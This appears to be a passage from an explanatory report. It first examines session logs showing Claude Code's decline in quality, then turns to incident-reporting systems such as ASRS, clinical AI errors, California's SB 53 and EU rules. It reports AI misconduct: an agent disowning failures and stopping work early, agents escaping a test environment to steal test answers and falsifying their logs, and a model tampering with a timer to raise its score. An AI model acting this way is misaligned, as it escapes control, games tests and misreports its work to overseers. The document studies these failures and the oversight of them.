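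The analysis covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking from 30 January to 1 April. The files came from one engineer, Ben Vanik, who also published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026). Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. This suggests that other engineers had the same trouble, but the figures cover only Vanik's sessions.

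### What the logs measured

The main measure was the number of files the agent read for each edit it made. An agent that changes a file without reading it, or without reading the code that depends on it, is more likely to break something. Vanik's analysis divided the logs into periods, which it labelled "good", "transition" and "degraded":

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
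| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The analysis also tracked the length of the agent's thinking. In early March Claude Code began to hide the text of the thinking, but each block still carried a coded signature that was longer when the thinking was longer. In the 7,146 blocks that contained both text and a signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971, so the analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden thinking. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

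Vanik had also written a script that ran whenever the agent tried to stop work. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" or "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it raised an alert and made the agent carry on. According to the analysis, the script raised 173 alerts in the 17 days after 8 March, about 10 a day, and none before.

### The missing start date

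The count of zero before 8 March is probably meaningless, because the script may not have been running then. Vanik gives no installation date, and the first logged alert is from 8 March. He wrote the script because the agent had begun to behave this way, and he added each phrase after a particular incident.

The analysis also records that Vanik had to correct the agent for disowning a failure 6 times before 8 March and 13 times afterwards. These numbers are small, but they show that the behaviour was not new. He could have tested the claim properly by running the finished script over his stored sessions from February.

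The later alerts are hard to interpret too. There were 2 on 16 March and 43 on 18 March, but the analysis does not include how many times the agent tried to stop on either day, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Adding phrases to the list would also have raised the count even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. The script treated any mention of a "known issue" or an "existing bug" as an evasion. That is reasonable if every test passed before the agent started, as Vanik's rules assumed, but on another project such a statement might be true.

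Claude Opus 4.6, the model Vanik was complaining about, wrote the analysis. Software can count tool calls reliably whatever the state of the model, but the write-up contains slips a careful analyst would have caught. The alerts add up to 149 by type and 176 by day, but the stated total is 173. A 642% increase in Vanik's use of the word "simplest" works out to about 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. The text ends with a plea, in Claude's voice, for Anthropic to restore its ability to think. Claude also wrote there that it cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking, so the plea adds no evidence to the counts.

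### A changing baseline

The "good" fortnight provides little data for comparison. It contains about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the "degraded" period, and Vanik says Claude had deleted the January logs that held most of his earlier work. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the first days of the logs must come from an older model. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in those days and 6.3 in the following week. Part of this drop may therefore reflect a difference between the two models rather than a fault in either.

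Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. Encouraged by the results, he moved in early March to between five and ten or more at a time, across ten projects. The true increase in requests to the model is unknown because the February logs are evidently incomplete. The analysis lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik that month but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The 80-fold increase it reports must therefore be too high.

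The meaning of a proxy measure can change when the work changes. Reading many files before an edit is a sign of care when an agent explores unfamiliar code, but it wastes time when the agent makes the same small correction in a dozen places. If, for example, exploratory work involves 8 reads per edit and routine work 1.5, a ratio of 6.6 means that 78% of edits were exploratory, and a ratio of 2.0 means that 8% were. A shift in Vanik's tasks would have to be very large to explain the whole fall, but a smaller shift could explain part of it.

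The other measures have similar problems. About a quarter of the requests in March came from agents that other agents had started, often to do research. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, the edit can look careless when it was not. The number of interruptions depends partly on how closely someone supervises the agents. A person watching ten sessions has less time to interrupt each one, and after 8 March Vanik stopped running agents in parallel and went back to supervising them closely, which gave him more chances to intervene.

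These doubts are more about how large the decline was than whether it happened. The agent was editing more files it had not read, and Vanik, an experienced user, was stopping it far more often. The logs were ample reason for Anthropic to investigate, though "70% less research" is not a reliable measure of how much worse the agent had become.

### Cherny's reply

According to the analysis, the decline in quality coincided "precisely" with the hiding of the thinking. Claude Code showed all thinking until 4 March, hid more than half of it by 8 March and all of it from 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this changed only the display. The model still did the thinking, but its text no longer appeared in the stored sessions, so anyone analysing those files could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking.

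Cherny also acknowledged two changes that had affected how long the model thought. One was adaptive thinking, introduced in February, which lets the model decide how much to think at each step. The other was a lower default effort setting, introduced in March.

His objection to the analysis was reasonable, but it cannot explain the fall in February. All the thinking was still visible then, so the files showed its length directly, and the median length had already dropped by two thirds. The objection is stronger for the period after 12 March, when every figure is an estimate from signatures. If Anthropic changed how it produced signatures when it began to hide the text, those estimates are wrong.

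A bigger problem is that the analysis's own figures do not fully fit its explanation that shorter thinking had made the agent careless. By its estimates, thinking was shortest in the first days of March and slightly longer after 12 March. Yet Vanik's interruptions tripled after 8 March and nearly doubled again in the last week of the logs, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. Something else must have contributed, whether in the agent or in how Vanik supervised it.

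Many customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it, but the analysis's hourly figures are no evidence of this. Before 8 March, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, and afterwards it was 8.8 times as long. That increase seemed to support the customers, but it comes from the two best hours after 8 March, which contained only 13 and 50 blocks of thinking. Without those hours, the ratio is 2.6 again.

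### Three faults

Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Executives later explained that the company had made changes to reduce delays and save tokens, the units in which it measures text, and had listed them in its public record of updates. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". On 23 April the company published a fuller account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

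| Change | In effect | Purpose | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits | Less thinking, and answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old thinking cleared from idle sessions | 26 March–10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16–20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

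Anthropic lowered the default effort because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the agent slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company told users about the change on screen, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic now says that lowering the default was the wrong tradeoff.

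The memory fault was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation so the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic wanted to clear that thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because reprocessing a long conversation takes a lot of computation. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster than they expected, because the system had to keep reprocessing text it would otherwise have stored.

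In its April instruction, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and keep most final answers under 100 words. Anthropic wrote the instruction for Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be verbose, but the older Opus 4.6 also did worse with it.

Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its API, which other companies' software uses to access them, was unaffected. It also told Nolan that growing demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. All three changes reduced the amount of text the model had to produce or process, so a shortage of computing power may have made the changes more attractive even without any secret rationing.

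### Why Anthropic's own checks missed them

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. The changes overlapped and affected different customers, so they did not all report the same fault. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

Many employees were using a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the memory bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

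The bug had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, but some customers routinely resumed such sessions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time working in them than in new sessions. A test that starts a new session and runs without a break would never trigger the bug, and an average across all sessions could hide it.

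The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the 3% drop only during its investigation, when it removed lines from the model's standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A drop of that size is easy to miss. If an agent normally completes 80% of the tasks in a 500-task evaluation, the second of two independent runs will score at least three points lower than the first about one time in eight, even when nothing has changed.

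Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the memory bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6.

### Lining up the dates

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had a serious problem. When she posted on 2 April, the lower effort setting and the memory bug were both in effect. The weekly figures from Vanik's logs show how little of the decline they can explain:

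| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Faults later confirmed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | None |
| 2 February | 6.3 | None |
| 9 February | 5.2 | None |
| 16 February | 2.8 | None |
| 23 February | 3.2 | None |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower effort from 4 March |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Lower effort |
| 16 March | 1.7 | Lower effort |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Lower effort, and the memory bug from 26 March |
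| 30 March (to 1 April) | 1.6 | Lower effort and the memory bug |

Most of the dates do not fit the three causes Anthropic found, though the symptoms may be similar. The ratio fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and more than four fifths of that fall had happened by the week of 16 February, more than a week before the first confirmed fault. The memory bug overlapped with only the last seven days of the logs. The instruction to write shorter messages came two weeks after Laurenzo's post, so it cannot have caused anything she reported. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but notes that Anthropic's findings do not verify all her claims.

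Adaptive thinking is the most obvious possible cause of the decline in February. Cherny examined five transcripts from another user, who had complained of invented details, and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort as the cause of those errors. The agent had done no thinking in the steps where it made up a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages, but its answers were correct in the steps where it reasoned deeply. Cherny said his team was investigating whether adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the steps with errors, and he gave the user a setting to turn adaptive thinking off.

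Five transcripts from one user cannot show how common this was. But Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking in its findings of 23 April, or say whether quality fell in February. The company could compare the length of thinking and the number of corrections across many customers before and after the change. Until it publishes such a comparison, the February decline could be due to adaptive thinking, the switch to a new model, Vanik's new way of working or a mixture of these.

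Other outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan does not explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completion rates into one number. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two earlier Claude models had scored 51% and 50%, so the rate barely changed. These tests compared models, but Anthropic's three faults were in the product around the model.

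Some complaints went beyond the three faults. InfoQ reports that one user still found the instruction to write briefly after Anthropic said it had been removed. Others said Claude Code was handing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

### Using logs to check a vendor

This was mainly a failure of quality. The harm was bad code, wasted time and lost money, but Kennedy warned that inexperienced programmers might put code into use without noticing serious defects.

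The method matters for safety because a company can change how an agent behaves without changing the model. A safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 in February could not have covered a setting Anthropic introduced in March or a bug it added three weeks later. Customers' logs record what the agent did after each change. The same kind of count could show whether an agent has become more likely to delete files without checking them, disable a failing test or claim to have finished work it has not done. Such a change could go unnoticed for much longer in an automated process that nobody watches than it did with Vanik watching.

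Logs would be better evidence if users recorded the model, the Claude Code version and the effort setting for every session, and ran any new script on old files as well as new ones. To find a cause, they would also have to vary one thing at a time. A team could do this with the setting Cherny recommended, by switching adaptive thinking on or off at random at the start of each session and having someone who does not know the setting judge the work. If 30 of 100 sessions needed serious correction with adaptive thinking on and 15 of 100 with it off, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 50 times.

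Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults. It promised to have more employees use the public version, to run broad evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual release would let the company compare customers with and without a change over the same days and with the same model. When Anthropic made these promises, the first fault had been public for about seven weeks, as the consultant Rajesh Jethwa pointed out to LeadDev.

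Vanik asked Anthropic to provide a count of thinking tokens with each response, even when the thinking text is hidden. Customers could then see within days if an update had shortened the thinking, instead of guessing its length from signatures. They would still need to look at the agent's work to know whether the change had done any harm.

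## Reporting channels and legal protection for what staff notice

Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code got further than most staff warnings. She posted it on the page where Anthropic collected fault reports, the head of the product replied, and his team could change the software. A private record leads to action only if someone receives it, checks it, has the authority to act on it and answers the person who made it. At Bristol, nobody checked the data Bolsin handed over, because the official who took the envelope filed it unread.

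### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation built a channel for such records in the 1970s. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics about hazards and mistakes that did not end in an accident. United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed the 1974 crash of a TWA airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, said it did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that the crash investigation convinced the industry and the government that the country needed a system for reporting near misses.

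The FAA opened its own scheme in spring 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Many in aviation did not trust a promise from the agency that could suspend their licences, according to Reynard, a former director of ASRS, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over, and ASRS began work in April 1976. The FAA still helps to fund ASRS, but NASA pays its director so that the system stays independent, according to a NASA briefing (2016).

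In the mid-1990s, staff handled a report like this:

1. A lawyer with a background in aviation read it. Reports of crimes went to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.
2. An analyst with experience of that kind of work decided whether to telephone the reporter for more detail.
3. The analyst removed the strip that carried the reporter's name and posted it back, stamped with the date, as a receipt.
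4. Staff deleted the names of other people, companies and aircraft. Airports appear in the database as "ZZZ", a standing joke among pilots.
5. The analyst recorded what had contributed to the event and what had stopped it from becoming an accident, and a second analyst checked the file.

ASRS returned the strip to the reporter with a thank-you letter, two blank forms and a safety newsletter. Reynard thought that people who saw no result would stop reporting. Because ASRS keeps no copy of the strip, nobody can force it to reveal who wrote a report, but it also can't ask the writer any more questions.

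Reporters get two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. In that case it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule by mistake;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
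- has no violation on record from the previous five years; and
- sent ASRS a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time. The FAA offered a broader waiver until 1979. Reynard believed that a reporting system might succeed without any waiver, but not if the regulator could use the reports as evidence.

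ASRS analysts may not contact other people to check a report, and they cannot order a repair. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert to someone who can investigate. They had issued more than 1,100 alert bulletins by about 1995. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had saved lives, but admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

ASRS counts cannot serve as rates, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report. Suppose two airports have the same traffic. At the first, pilots make 60 runway errors and report 10% of them, which produces 6 reports. At the second, they make 20 errors and report 60%, which produces 12. The second airport is safer but has twice as many reports. The penalty waiver distorts the counts further, because pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report.

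Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. ASRS received about 297,000 reports in its first 19 years, or some 16,000 a year. By May 2017 it had more than 1.3 million (NASA, 2017), which means it received about 46,000 a year after the first 19 years. The annual number of reports nearly tripled, but flying did not become three times as dangerous. The reports are useful for identifying hazards and learning how people came to make mistakes, and more than 70% of those in Reynard's time contained an admission of human error.

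### Errors by clinical AI

Hospitals are still building channels for reporting faults in AI software. In June 2025, staff at Erlanger Baroness Hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test, lost his job and admitted that he had been taking leftover fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, since March. The hospital used AI software called Sentri7 to detect such thefts. When the hospital audited his records, it found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, and other discrepancies that the software should have flagged, according to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

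The cause is still unclear. The state nursing board wrote that the software was in an "initial learning phase". Speaking generally, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, which makes the software, said it has no such phase because the company trains it on a new hospital's past data. One outside expert suspected that hospital staff had used it wrongly. Another said these programs work less well in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

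A 2022 study tested the software on 22 nurses whom hospitals had already caught stealing. It reported that the software found all of them, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. But the test could not show how many uncaught thieves the software misses, and the study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software.

The Erlanger staff recognised that a colleague was in trouble but did not recognise the software fault. The fault became public only because the nursing board mentioned it in a disciplinary order. Hospitals must report stolen drugs to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, but nobody has to report that monitoring software failed to detect the theft. Other hospitals with the same software may have had the same problem without hearing about this one. Erlanger prepared a statement but never released it. A spokesperson said its lawyers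 were debating whether this was "something we want to talk about at all".

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, began inviting voluntary reports of AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. The reports go to its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, which ASRS may not do, and tell the sender what they found. If they confirm a hazard, they warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. ECRI can only recommend a repair, and unlike the FAA it cannot waive a penalty.

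ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. A reporting channel can do little for the unsure group, because they cannot tell whether they have anything to report.

Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, said this is so common because patients and staff may not know that AI is influencing care, and hospitals often cannot trace an event to a particular system. Duke has more than 100 algorithms to track. A faulty algorithm can repeat an error with many patients and clinicians, each of whom sees a single odd result. Duke is adding a box to its incident form for staff to indicate that AI was involved, and has opened an inbox for lesser problems, according to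 Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Reviewers who understand AI then look for the cause.

Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, which has a similar option on its form, calls it "a weak solution", because staff may blame an AI error on something else. In simulations, 75% of doctors missed an error in AI-drafted replies to patients. If the same were true in practice, at most 25 of every 100 such errors could reach the form, and only 5 would if doctors reported a fifth of the errors they noticed. MedStar is therefore planning to test its AI tools regularly as well. Hospitals could also have their software log which AI tool contributed to each note or decision, so that investigators wouldn't have to rely on a nurse knowing.

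### Privacy, lawsuits and retaliation

The legal risk of disclosing a tally depends heavily on who sees it. HIPAA, the American health privacy rules, lets hospital staff show patient information to a health regulator or their own lawyer if they believe in good faith that the care is endangering patients. This exception does not cover disclosures to journalists or on social media. The Defend Trade Secrets Act similarly protects people who reveal a company's secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not protect an engineer who posts the same secrets online.

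A tally can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Since 2005, federal law has generally kept out of court the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for certified patient safety organisations, so that hospitals can be frank in them. A nurse's private notebook does not qualify because she keeps it outside that system. Lawyers for a patient or an accused colleague may be able to demand it. She is safer if she writes down what she saw and when, and leaves out patients' names and guesses about who was to blame. Without names, though, the entries are harder to check unless the hospital can match them to its own records.

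Protection from retaliation varies by state. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe to be illegal, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The law does not cover contractors or warnings about dangers that don't involve illegal conduct. New York's law does cover warnings about substantial dangers to public health or safety.

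### What AI developers must report in California

California added specific rules for AI companies in September 2025. SB 53 applies to those that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 calculations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

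- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

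A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Only the deception category can include a near miss. Legislators narrowed some of the other categories to cases of actual harm while the bill was in progress, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

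In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. A state official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deception to defeat monitoring. Whether this showed a greater catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and under the law the developer makes that judgement first.

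Most problems that staff and users notice are far less dramatic:

| What someone notices | Why SB 53 would not normally require a report |
|---|---|
| A chatbot update flatters users and feeds their delusions | It is not one of the four kinds of incident |
| A model tampers with a timer to improve its test score | Nobody is hurt, and it reveals little about catastrophic risk |
| A coding agent starts editing files it has not read | The quality of the work falls, but the developer keeps control |
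| An AI scribe leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes | It is an ordinary error, even if the patient suffers for it |

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the sender every month and show the reports to directors every quarter. The law protects all employees who report violations of SB 53 itself.

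The Institute for Law & AI points out several gaps in SB 53. The law leaves unclear how many employees it covers, and it excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. A danger to 40 people is too small to qualify. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause" to believe the warning. A tester who just has a feeling that something is wrong with a model could send a warning and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them and retaliated. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report an incident but only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, although the whistleblower can also sue.

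After the attack on Hugging Face, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to widen the law to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November his advisers recommended more incident reporting, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, and protection for contractors and former employees. Legislators have not yet voted on any of these proposals.

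That month California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had ignored or missed warning signs before the attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

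### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, have had to report such incidents without undue delay.

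Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medicine or hiring, will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone may have died because of the system. But amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

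Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers current and former employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. An organisation that receives a report through its internal channel must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. Because the directive protects reports of breaches, an engineer who notices a worrying but lawful change in a model has less protection. Near misses also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

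### Making a tally official

A hospital or company that discovers a useful tally may want to adopt it. An unofficial tally usually ends when its keeper changes jobs or gets tired of it. Nobody else checks the entries, and nobody has to act on them. An organisation that takes over the tally can standardise the definitions, compare entries with its own data and make someone responsible for replying.

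Staff may write less once they know who will read their records. The best evidence comes from 1975, when the FAA had promised not to punish people who reported safety problems, but they remained wary until NASA took over the reporting program. People are also wary of offending those they depend on. A staff member at METR told California's Senate that outside auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies they examine.

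The evidence on compulsory reporting is weaker. Reynard thought it might produce more reports but shallower ones, because people fill in the boxes and worry about how someone will use their answers. However, he ran a voluntary system and gave no data comparing the two. The American hospitals that HHS OIG studied failed to pass on most of the harm events they were required to report, so compulsion does not guarantee complete records. Clearer definitions might help, but they leave out whatever their writers did not foresee, which is what a tally is most useful for noticing.

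The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) may offer a way to get most of the benefits of both unofficial notes and official reporting, because people choose what to report and describe it in their own words, while the handling is entirely official. A hospital or AI company could let staff keep whatever notes they like and appoint someone outside their chain of command to receive any entry they pass on. That person would have to check it against the organisation's data, reply within a month and take confirmed hazards to a manager with the power to stop the system. Managers should not judge a team by its number of entries, because the team could improve its figures by keeping quiet.

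If 200 employees each sent one entry a month and each entry took half an hour to check, checking them would take 100 hours a month, more than half of one person's working time. Many entries would look trivial, but the recipient could not safely skip them. ASRS staff found that they could not tell in advance which reports were trivial, because a report that seemed unimportant sometimes made sense only when read with others.

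Informality is no longer an advantage when someone wants to use the tally to compare hospitals or accuse a colleague. For those purposes, the organisation needs a fixed definition of what to count, a denominator, and reviewers who do not know whom the result would implicate. It should start a new count, because it cannot add these safeguards to entries that people have already chosen to record.
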